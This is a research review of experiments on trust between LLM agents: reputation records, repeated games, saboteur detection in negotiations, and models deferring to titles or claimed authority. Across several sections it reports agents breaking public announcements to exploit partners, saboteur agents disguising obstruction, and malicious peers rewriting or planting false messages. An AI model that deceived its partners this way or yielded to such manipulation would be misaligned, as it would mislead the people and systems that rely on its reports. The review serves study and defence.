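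In tests with several kinds of attack, the method caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of harmless ones. A rival method that used a language model to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. In one set of physics questions, an attacker who intercepted and rewrote messages succeeded 94.6% of the time without protection and 23.5% with it. When there was no attack, the protection slightly raised the system's error rate, from 39.6% to 42.6%.

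The system can also keep a record of each sender and remove an agent if it has flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. The senior reviewer, with eight errors in twenty reports, would stay well below the threshold even if the system caught every error. So would a sender that told the truth nineteen times and then lied about a large payment.

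The record also consists of the system's own judgments rather than outcomes. If the classifiers mistake an honest agent's terse style for a fault, they will probably do so again, and the agent will build up a bad record without making an error. *Epistemic Context Learning* has a similar weakness, because a model that misjudges an old answer will credit the wrong peer.

The three methods need different things:

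| Method | What it requires | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles from past answers | A model that can answer enough of the old questions | The old questions are too hard, or a trusted peer turns wrong |
| Σ-Mem | Feedback on whether each peer was right | Feedback is rare, or the record is mixed |
| Attention scores | Access to a model's internal workings, labelled examples of faulty messages, and a way to look up facts | A false message is well written and nobody can look up the facts |

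The last weakness is serious for the coordinator. The unlabelled agent's warning is clear, relevant and coherent whether or not the config has gone back to its old value, and a web search can't show whether it has. Any method that looks only at the message would fail on Zhu and colleagues' pairs of identical true and false messages. However, attention scores work on the first message from a stranger, when the other two methods have no information to use.

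The coordinator already has outcomes for twenty reports from each agent, so ordinary software, rather than a language model, can count how often each agent was right. Giving the model a short profile based on those counts avoids the mistakes that models make when they grade old answers. The model can then be used just to assess tonight's two messages.

A receiver with a record of its peers should still read their answers critically. Feng and colleagues tested a version of Σ-Mem that chose a peer from memory alone, without reading the answers. When the record was mixed, the four larger central models scored six to ten points higher if they also read the answers. When 90% of the eligible problems had been swapped and the record pointed clearly to one peer, four of the five models did better by choosing from memory alone. How much a receiver should rely on its own reading therefore depends on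 how clear the record is and how well it can judge the question itself.

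## Experiments on how trust between agents forms, breaks and recovers

In the quiz-style tests, a model reads a finished record and answers one question. An agent in a working team builds the record as it goes, and it is worse off if it relies on the wrong partner. Repeated games, in which the same agents meet many times, are closer to this situation. Researchers can observe how each agent treats a partner after the partner behaves well, after it fails, and after it behaves well again.

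### Counting the checks an agent skips

An agent can say it trusts a partner at no cost to itself. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, therefore measures trust by how often agents pay to check each other's work. Four agents, A to D, play a series of escape-room games. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits the correct four-part password. For the other three puzzles, an agent can see who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round it has three options:

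- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password, using its teammates' answers without seeing them.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each keeps its remaining coins as its score. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

A, B and C run on the model under test. D is a program that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen chooses. The others can only infer that D was wrong, either because an agent that checked D's puzzle got a different answer or because a volunteer died.

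Some models check their teammates more than others do, however those teammates behave. Chen therefore compares each model with a copy of itself that has no memory of earlier games. By this measure, a model has formed trust if it checks its teammates much less than the memoryless copy does.

The table shows the total number of checks A, B and C made per game, in games where D was right. Each figure in brackets is the approximate number of those checks that were on D's puzzle, which is the total multiplied by the share Chen reports for D.

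| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.00) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (1.18) | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.11 (0.52) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (1.25) | 2.20 (0.53) | 2.19 (0.54) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.07) | 2.32 (0.46) |
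| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (1.58) | 5.69 (1.38) | 5.17 (1.12) |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut it by about 40%, from an already low level, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

The totals measure trust in the team better than trust in D. Even without any history, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely checked D, because they began with the first two puzzles and D always held the fourth. Nearly all of their reduction was therefore in checks on copies of themselves. Part of the drop may also come from the team learning a routine. One Opus agent wrote that the earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round, and a game that short leaves little time for checking. Chen replies that the puzzles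 change every game, so an agent that skips a check is still risking its life on someone else's answer. This is a fair reason to treat the totals as a measure of reliance on teammates, but the bracketed figures better measure trust in one particular partner. Those fell by 86% for Opus and 58% for Sonnet.

### Where suspicion falls after a failure

After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. D received 48% of GPT-5.1's checks, compared with 7% of the memoryless copy's. GPT-5.1's total was still below the memoryless level, which Chen interprets as D earning back part of its discount over the ten correct games that followed. The bracketed figures suggest instead that GPT-5.1 had come to trust its other teammates more than strangers, and D less, since it checked D almost three times as often as its memoryless copy did and the other agents only about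 a quarter as often.

Chen classes Opus and Sonnet as models that respond to a failure by re-checking the whole team. After one early failure, a little over half of Opus's extra checks went to agents that had made no mistake. Sonnet made no extra checks, so this test can't show which agents it would check. When D failed in both of the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at D. The division between the two kinds of model therefore holds after a single failure, but not once the evidence against D is stronger. Checking everyone may be sensible at first, since a volunteer's death shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

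Re-checking every agent after one makes a mistake creates extra work for the whole team. If the coordinator responded to a bad report from the senior reviewer by re-checking the unlabelled agent too, it would spend time on an agent whose record had not changed. Chen suggests that operators look for this pattern in their logs, which show who checks whom.

A failure in the first game prevents trust from forming. To see trust break after it had formed, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in the fourth and fifth. Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet's rose from 2.20 to 2.87. Checking fell as D went back to answering correctly, but at the end of the eleven games most models still checked D more than they checked a partner that had never failed.

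### Whether the order of failures should matter

Chen also claims that failures close together leave a deeper scar than the same number spread apart. The evidence is the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at D:

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.527 | 0.573 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.368 | 0.237 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.274 | 0.388 |

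Sonnet's results fit the claim. Two failures at the start more than doubled D's share, while two spread-out failures had no more effect than one. Opus's results fit only in part, because the cluster at the start left it more suspicious than the spread-out failures did, but the cluster in the middle left it less suspicious.

These averages are not quite comparable, however, because the figure for failures in games 4 and 5 includes three games before D had failed. If Opus treated D in those games as it treated a partner that never failed, and made the same number of checks in every game, its share for the later games would be about 0.35, close to the spread figure.

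The spread figure would be lower than the figure for games 1 and 2 even if placement made no difference, because it includes three games after only one failure. If placement made no difference, the expected spread figure would be about 0.43 for Opus, not far above the actual 0.368, and 0.46 for Sonnet, about twice the actual 0.237. Clustering therefore seems to have a large effect in Sonnet and a small one in Opus.

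Chen ran each schedule that included failures only ten times per model, and the schedule without failures five times, and gives no confidence interval for this comparison. Clustering the failures changed only where the models checked, since each model made almost the same total number of checks after two early failures as after two spread-out ones.

If a partner's reliability never changes, the order of its failures is irrelevant. The counting model gives the same estimate for any record of nine correct answers and two wrong ones, so Sonnet's reaction would be an error. If reliability can drift, order matters, but a forgetting factor would support the opposite reaction. It gives more weight to a failure in game 5 than to one in game 2, so by the end of the run the spread failures should lower the estimate of D's reliability more.

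A better defence of Sonnet is that partners may go through good and bad spells, for instance when a data source breaks for a day. Suppose D is right 95% of the time in a good spell and 50% in a bad one, is equally likely to start in either, and has a 10% chance of switching from one to the other between games. Immediately after the second failure, the chance that D's next answer is correct is 55% if the failures were in games 1 and 2, and 59% if they were in games 1 and 5. After game 11, the figures are 86% and 85%, so clustered failures justify slightly more suspicion only for a short time.

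In games 9 to 11, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D when the failures had come in games 1 and 2, compared with 39% when they had come in games 4 and 5. An agent with few checks to spare should use them on its least reliable partner, so a high share can be reasonable, but it is hard to see why older failures should attract more checks. The other two models checked D more after the later failures, with GPT-5.1's share rising from 82% to 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 21% to 43%. Chen suggests that these two models react more strongly when a failure breaks an established record, but they may just give more weight to recent events.

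Sonnet's reaction may have more to do with how its memory works. The agents carry a running summary from game to game, and Chen suggests that failures in two consecutive games get summarized as "D is unreliable", while two scattered failures don't. The agents also have to work out that D was at fault, and a second failure in the next game can confirm a suspicion that the summary would have dropped by four games later. Counting failures with ordinary software would avoid this problem.

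### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking more than five times a game, whatever its teammates did. It had the lowest score under every schedule, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins per agent per game, while GPT-5.1 had the highest, between 2.60 and 3.80. When D was always right, each Flash agent spent about 1.9 of its four coins on checking and lost more than half of the rest by failing to escape. Under the schedules with failures, 99% of Flash agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered, and 1% because a volunteer was wrong.

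Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. This is true in a game where somebody dies for every round of delay, but for the coordinator, a failed release would cost ten times as much as a night's delay.

The models being compared also differ in more than trust. Flash may be indecisive for reasons unrelated to its teammates. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust, yet it had the third-best score when D was reliable, because it had checked little from the start.

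The ranking of the models between the best and the worst depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was reliable and about 1.9 when D failed twice at the start. Sonnet scored 3.08 and 2.71 in the same two conditions. An agent that does well in a dependable team may therefore do badly in one where partners often fail.

### Promises that agents keep or break

D's reliability changed only on Chen's schedule, but language models' honesty can change within a few rounds without any such schedule. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six classic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. It then saw what everyone had done and rated each of the others from 1 to 5 on whether they kept their word. It received these ratings when it planned the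 next round.

An agent should forget old results when its partners' behaviour changes over time, as it did in two games. In the first, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round, 22% in the fourth and 5% in the last. A receiver that weighted all ten rounds equally would have estimated that they keep their word about 75% of the time, when the recent figure was about 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 agents improved in the same way, and their average rating of one another rose from 1.00 to 4.19. In the second game, where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the group, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to 33%.

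A model's record in one game was a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude never broke an announcement in a game that rewarded matching the others' effort, but broke 62% of its announcements in the game about bearing a cost. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97% across the six games, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%. Where models broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. These plans are text the models generated, so they may not show what determined the choice.

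The *diner's dilemma* shows that a rating for keeping one's word can leave out what matters to the receiver. Five agents split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each agent nets $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one, but an agent gains an extra $3.80 by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one, whatever the others order.

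In groups made up only of Llama agents, nearly all of them announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking 98% of their announcements. They earned an average of $2.99, almost the best result the group could achieve, yet gave each other an average rating of 1.07. The ratings reflected only the broken announcements, even though their partners' behaviour was predictable and helpful.

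When a single Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of $0.02 per round, compared with $2.62 for each Claude agent. Shi and colleagues explain such gaps by saying that Llama adjusts its behaviour to announcements as if they were commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This explanation is consistent with the results from groups in which Llama played with GPT-5.2 agents, which broke 79% of their announcements.

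It fits the Claude groups less well, because the Claude agents broke only 14% of their promises. The average earnings are what we would expect if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Llama was apparently losing money to partners who had mostly told it the truth about what they would order. Its rating of them rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, which was reasonable given their honesty, but the gap in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

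### Choosing partners by their record

Agents gain more from a record when they can use it to choose whom to deal with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested this with twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the main test, the researchers described half of the agents as selfish and half as cooperative. The agents played the *prisoner's dilemma* in pairs. In this game, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

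In the researchers' system, RepuNet, an agent writes an assessment of its partner after each encounter, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay in contact. It can also gossip about the partner to another agent, which rates how credible the gossip is. Two further tests applied RepuNet to a voluntary energy-saving programme and to investments that a partner could misuse. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end.

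| What the agents used | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Assessments only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the increase in cooperation came from assessments based on an agent's own dealings, and adding gossip raised cooperation by only two to four points. The agents in the last row still remembered their earlier encounters, so remembering what a partner had done was not enough to sustain cooperation without a step that turned the memories into a judgment of the partner.

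The result has two weaknesses as evidence for shared history. First, RepuNet also has each agent assess its own standing, which may encourage good behaviour regardless of its partners' records. Ren and colleagues did not test the system with meaningless scores, which would have separated the two effects. Second, the test may understate the value of gossip. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving test was positive, so it seldom warned agents about bad partners. In a group of twenty, an agent also soon has its own experience of many of the others.

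### Knowing whom to distrust, and acting on it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran a test with meaningless scores. Five organisations negotiate the terms of a project. They have to settle five issues, choosing one of four options for each, and a deal passes if at least four organisations vote for it. Every organisation privately assigns its own values to the options and has a minimum total that it should accept. One party is a saboteur that wants no deal and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Of the 1,024 possible deals, seven to ten met the minimums of all four honest parties.

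The same parties met for twenty negotiations over different terms. They carried nothing from one to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores:

- **Counts.** The model reports how many good and bad things each party did, and the beta reputation system turns the counts into a score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
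- **A rubric.** The model scores each party on five measures, such as how often its votes contradict its stated priorities.
- **Free judgment.** The model chooses its own criteria.

The researchers counted the saboteur as detected when an honest agent scored it lowest of the four other parties, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

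The best method depended on the model. Over all twenty negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with free judgment (98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%). Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, did best with the rubric (96% to 97%) and worst with free judgment (75% to 89%). The counts gave about 90% to 95% with both models. A designer who hasn't tested a particular model is therefore safer having it supply the observations and using a formula for the arithmetic.

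Detecting the saboteur did not by itself lead to more deals. Agents that received the scores and an explanation of what they meant did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. When the researchers also told agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate rose in all six conditions, by 9 to 23 percentage points. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 68.5%, came in a second setting with only one hard bargainer. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, also in the second setting, and it had no significant gain in the main one.

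The instructions might have made agents more willing to agree regardless of the scores. To test this, the researchers gave agents the same instructions but fixed every score at 0.5. Agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of four comparisons and rose by 3.5 in the fourth. With random scores, the changes ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 10, and none was statistically significant. The 10-point rise occurred with Grok in the second setting, where real scores had raised agreement by 23 points. Perhaps only 13 of those 23 points came from the information in the scores about the other parties.

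Another test separated the quality of the scores from how the agents used them. The researchers took the scores Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had instructions. The table shows agreement rates in the second setting.

| Method | Scores without instructions | The same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
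| Free judgment | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Sarker and colleagues call this loss the *trust–agreement gap*. They define it as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, so each one they test gives a minimum for the gap. Here the minimum was between 16.5 and 30.5 points. In the main setting it was 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

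The voting rule explains why agents could easily fail to benefit from good trust scores. A deal needs four votes out of five, so if the saboteur is sure to vote no, every honest party has a veto. A hard bargainer that has identified the saboteur should therefore be more willing to accept a reasonable offer from someone else. In about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores in the main setting, one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected a deal that would have suited every honest party. These bargainers had usually identified the saboteur, but they mentioned in their reasoning in only 0.8% of cases that their own vote was decisive. Some voted no because they expected the deal to fail anyway.

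With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking and that they should settle. Gemini disregarded its scores in 74% to 94% of these decisive rejections, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. Gemini's scores were more accurate than Grok's with free judgment, but it gained less from them.

The results may not carry over to every model or every kind of saboteur. The researchers tested four other model versions but left them out of the main analysis, because these either reached agreement more than 94% of the time without any scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum. The saboteur obstructed from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would detect one that behaves well until the stakes are high, like the enemy in Sobel's model.

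The coordinator could fail to use an accurate record in the same way. It might read in its notes that the unlabelled agent is the more reliable of the two, yet still release the new version because a senior reviewer approved it. Its developer should also tell it what the record implies, for example that it should open the config before releasing anything the unlabelled agent has warned about. Gemini's results suggest that a model may ignore even clear instructions of this kind, so for a rule this simple, it would be safer to have ordinary software block the release until someone has opened the file.

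## Experiments on titles, roles and claimed expertise

The title "senior reviewer" could sway the coordinator even if its own notes favour the unlabelled agent. To measure the effect of a title alone, researchers usually give a model no record of the senders. They keep the question and the senders' answers the same and change only the label.

### One title among six peers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read invented one-line answers attributed to six peers and answered again. In some versions, one peer had a title such as "team leader" or "research director".

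When three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, a single title raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. It also lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. Agreement among the peers mattered much more. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, and a title raised this only to 65.0%.

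The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 4.1% of its correct answers when the peers were split and 95.5% when they were unanimously wrong. Unanimity had much less effect on Gemma 2-9B, which gave up 10.5% when the peers were split and 18.4% when they were unanimously wrong. But giving one of the split peers a title raised Gemma's figure to 16.2%, close to the 18.4% it gave up when six untitled peers agreed on a wrong answer.

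Qu and colleagues also varied the number of titled peers from one to five, with all the titled peers giving one answer and all the untitled peers giving another. With five titled peers instead of one, the models switched to the titled peers' answer more often, and the increase was similar whether that answer was right (about 30 percentage points) or wrong (28 points). However, the titled peers also went from a minority of one to a majority of five, so much of the increase may come from their numbers rather than their titles.

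When asked to reason step by step, the models abandoned fewer of their correct answers to agree with unanimous peers (36.5%, down from 63.9%), but they also became less likely to accept a correction.

### Whether an expert's disagreement helps

A title that makes a model change its answer more often could still be useful if most of the changes were corrections. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) derive the condition for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, changing answers raises its accuracy only if it changes wrong answers at more than a/(1−a) times the rate at which it changes correct ones. At 90% accuracy, it would have to change wrong answers at more than nine times that rate.

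The experiment used 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After each model answered, it read that another assistant had given the opposite answer. Some versions of this message added that the other assistant specialized in the subject. The last two models in the table answered only 250 questions, with a slightly different prompt.

| Model | Correct answers given up (no label → specialist) | Wrong answers corrected (no label → specialist) | Change in accuracy after the specialist disagreed |
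|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% → 16.9% | 21.6% → 28.2% | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% → 23.3% | 16.1% → 26.1% | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% → 10.2% | 20.2% → 22.6% | −6.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.8% → 12.6% | 14.8% → 22.2% | −8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% → 1.4% | 18.5% → 14.8% | +0.4 points |

GPT-4o mini initially answered 87% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give up about 147 correct answers to the specialist and correct about 37 wrong ones. With an unlabelled assistant, it would give up 87 correct answers and correct 28 wrong ones, so the label accounts for nearly half of the net loss. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the loss came from the disagreement, and removing the label would not have helped.

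In a stricter test, the labelled and unlabelled assistants gave the same two-sentence argument. The label still made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. The effect was smaller across four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, with an average increase of 2.0 points.

The models also responded to claims about the specialist's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers after a specialist disagreed, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the specialist "may be wrong". When the prompt instead added that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past, the share rose to 8.8%. All five models in this test changed fewer answers after the warning and more after the claim of a good record, though the increase was statistically significant in only two. A claimed good record is still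 stated authority, because the model has not seen any of the specialist's past answers.

Giving a model an exact reliability figure may not solve the problem either. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knew the adviser's accuracy. The model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when advice contradicted it, and by close to the right amount when advice agreed with it. The coordinator's developer could avoid this by having ordinary software apply the odds rule as well as keep the counts.

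### Human experts, other models and verified sources

The senders in these tests were supposedly other AI assistants or people with ordinary names. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, directly compared human experts with other language models. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three tests and told them that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had given it.

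| Test | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same effect as other models. On the reading test, the models got 10% to 12% of the questions wrong without any advice, so they would have made most of the errors in the 16.0% anyway. Nine other models therefore misled them on only about one question in twenty, while nine experts misled them on about one in four.

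In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their own answers. When they did, they sided with the human in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the test, if the human was described as an expert, but in only 28% to 40% if the human was described as a friend. The label "human" therefore gave no advantage without the word "expert".

A label can also describe where an answer came from. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, with a wrong answer in place of X. Seven of eight models then abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not make more errors. Less authoritative wording had less effect, and most models were also less likely to adopt the same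 wrong answer when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

Kumar and Chopra then identified one pattern of activity inside the models that appeared when a source endorsed an answer and another that appeared when a user did, and they removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to defer to users who claim expertise may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a message marked "verified".

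The effect of a source's prestige can depend on the claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. When the claim was absolutist, greater prestige moved the models away from it.

A sender can also seem expert without a title, so removing titles from messages wouldn't stop a capable sender from sounding like an authority. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a decision after reading the opinions of five peers, some secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. When the deciding agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, it made more mistakes if the dishonest peers ran on stronger models. Longer arguments also misled agents more.

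### What a title does to the agent that holds it

In all of these tests, the titled sender was a line of text, so its title could affect only the receiver. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better, with six turns each. One had the role "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles. The researchers sorted the titles into three kinds:

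- *Legitimate* power comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management).
- *Referent* power comes from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor).
- *Expert* power comes from knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney).

They measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched the one the titled agent had made after its first turn. The table gives the average rise in this agreement from the first turn to the fourth, in percentage points, calculated from their published results.

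| Kind of title | GPT-4o, FairEval texts | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat texts | DeepSeek R1, FairEval texts | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones in both models. The figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where the three kinds had about the same effect. DeepSeek's agents agreed so often from the start that there was little room for a difference to appear.

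A second experiment suggests that the titles mainly affected the agents that held them. The researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and gave the second agent a title without changing what either had said. On the FairEval texts, two untitled GPT-4o agents made the same choice 91% of the time at the start. That fell to between 54% and 74% when the second agent had a title, because the titled agent was less inclined to agree with the first. On the same texts, DeepSeek's General Public agent agreed with its partner 96% to 100% of the time by the fourth turn, whether or not the partner had a title.

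Choi and colleagues therefore attribute the influence of titles both to titled agents keeping to their positions and to untitled agents giving way easily. A titled agent that rated both texts equally had no such influence. The task has no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the titled agents were right to hold firm. But if the company puts "senior reviewer" in the reviewer's own instructions, the reviewer may be slower to admit a mistake.

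### Pressure from a superior

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested newer models and compared several kinds of standing. Each model played a senior associate in an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturing client should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the client had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1,950,000. After the agent gave its estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) told it that the figure was too high or too low, without giving a reason.

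The table shows how much further each challenge moved the estimate than a neutral request to confirm it did. The difference is a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's, so ten points equal $110,000 in the example. A negative number means the challenge moved the estimate less than the neutral request did.

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
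|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | 22.2 | 12.4 | 29.7 | −6.0 |

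The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved much less than the smaller open models, and only towards the more cautious figure. They almost always kept their estimate when the partner called it too high, but sometimes raised it when the partner called it too low. These increases usually returned the estimate to the audit team's figure after the model had lowered it in response to the client's documents. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Gemma and this version of Qwen moved in whichever direction the partner pushed. Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, since all three GPT-6 models moved only one way.

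Rank mattered less than one might expect. For Claude Opus and most GPT-6 settings, Wang could not distinguish the partner's effect from the fellow associate's. An outsider with no stake in the result influenced the models about as much as a colleague did, whereas the CFO, who had a stake, influenced most of them very little. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered their estimates at the CFO's request.

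Wang also read the reasons the agents gave. Agents that changed their estimates usually recalculated them from the case documents and seldom mentioned the person who had objected. Wang concludes that they treated standing as a reason to redo the estimate rather than as an order to follow. The results only partly support this. Recalculating from the same documents should give the same answer whichever way the partner complains, but the two complaints moved Gemma's estimates 136 points apart and the GPT-6 models' estimates 8 to 23 points apart. A model can therefore write out a new calculation and still reach the answer its superior wanted.

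Because the partner directs and reviews the associate's work, auditing standards make the partner's comment a legitimate reason for the associate to look again, though it is not evidence about the client's losses. Similarly, if the senior reviewer told the coordinator that it was worrying too much about the release, the coordinator could reasonably check its work again, but should change its estimate only if the check gave it a reason to.

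### The case for titles

These experiments are weaker evidence against trusting titles than they seem, because the researchers assigned titles without regard to who was right, and the models could not have known this. In a company whose senior reviewers were usually right, following them would often improve the results. Tang and Lin point out that a receiver can rationally change its mind in response to an expert label when the label carries information about reliability.

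Whether the receiver should defer then depends on how much reliability the label indicates. On a yes-or-no question, a receiver that is 87% sure of its own answer should defer to a lone dissenter only if the dissenter is more than 87% reliable. "Specialized in medicine" may not indicate that much reliability to a model that has the relevant excerpt, but it could easily be enough when the receiver is only 60% sure.

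Titles are most useful for newcomers, because a receiver with no record to consult needs some default level of trust. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge sources, defines a source's authority as how far to trust it by default, apart from the content of any one document. A title can also settle who decides when two agents disagree and neither can persuade the other.

Qu and colleagues, however, argue that a system that gives some agents more weight should base that weight on evidence such as past calibration or reliability on the task. They also worry about security, because an attacker who can write "research director" next to a name gains influence with almost no effort. A signed credential would prevent such forgery.

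This argument is persuasive once a sender has a record, but it doesn't help with a new sender. A title can supply the starting counts in the probability model, and checked reports can then outweigh it. The company could do this in software and remove titles from the reports the coordinator reads, while keeping them in the part of the system that decides who may stop a release. The coordinator would lose no information and would be less likely to overreact to a title.

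### Titles against contrary records

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) come closest to testing what a model does when it sees both a label and a record that contradicts it. They first asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, without showing them any record. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

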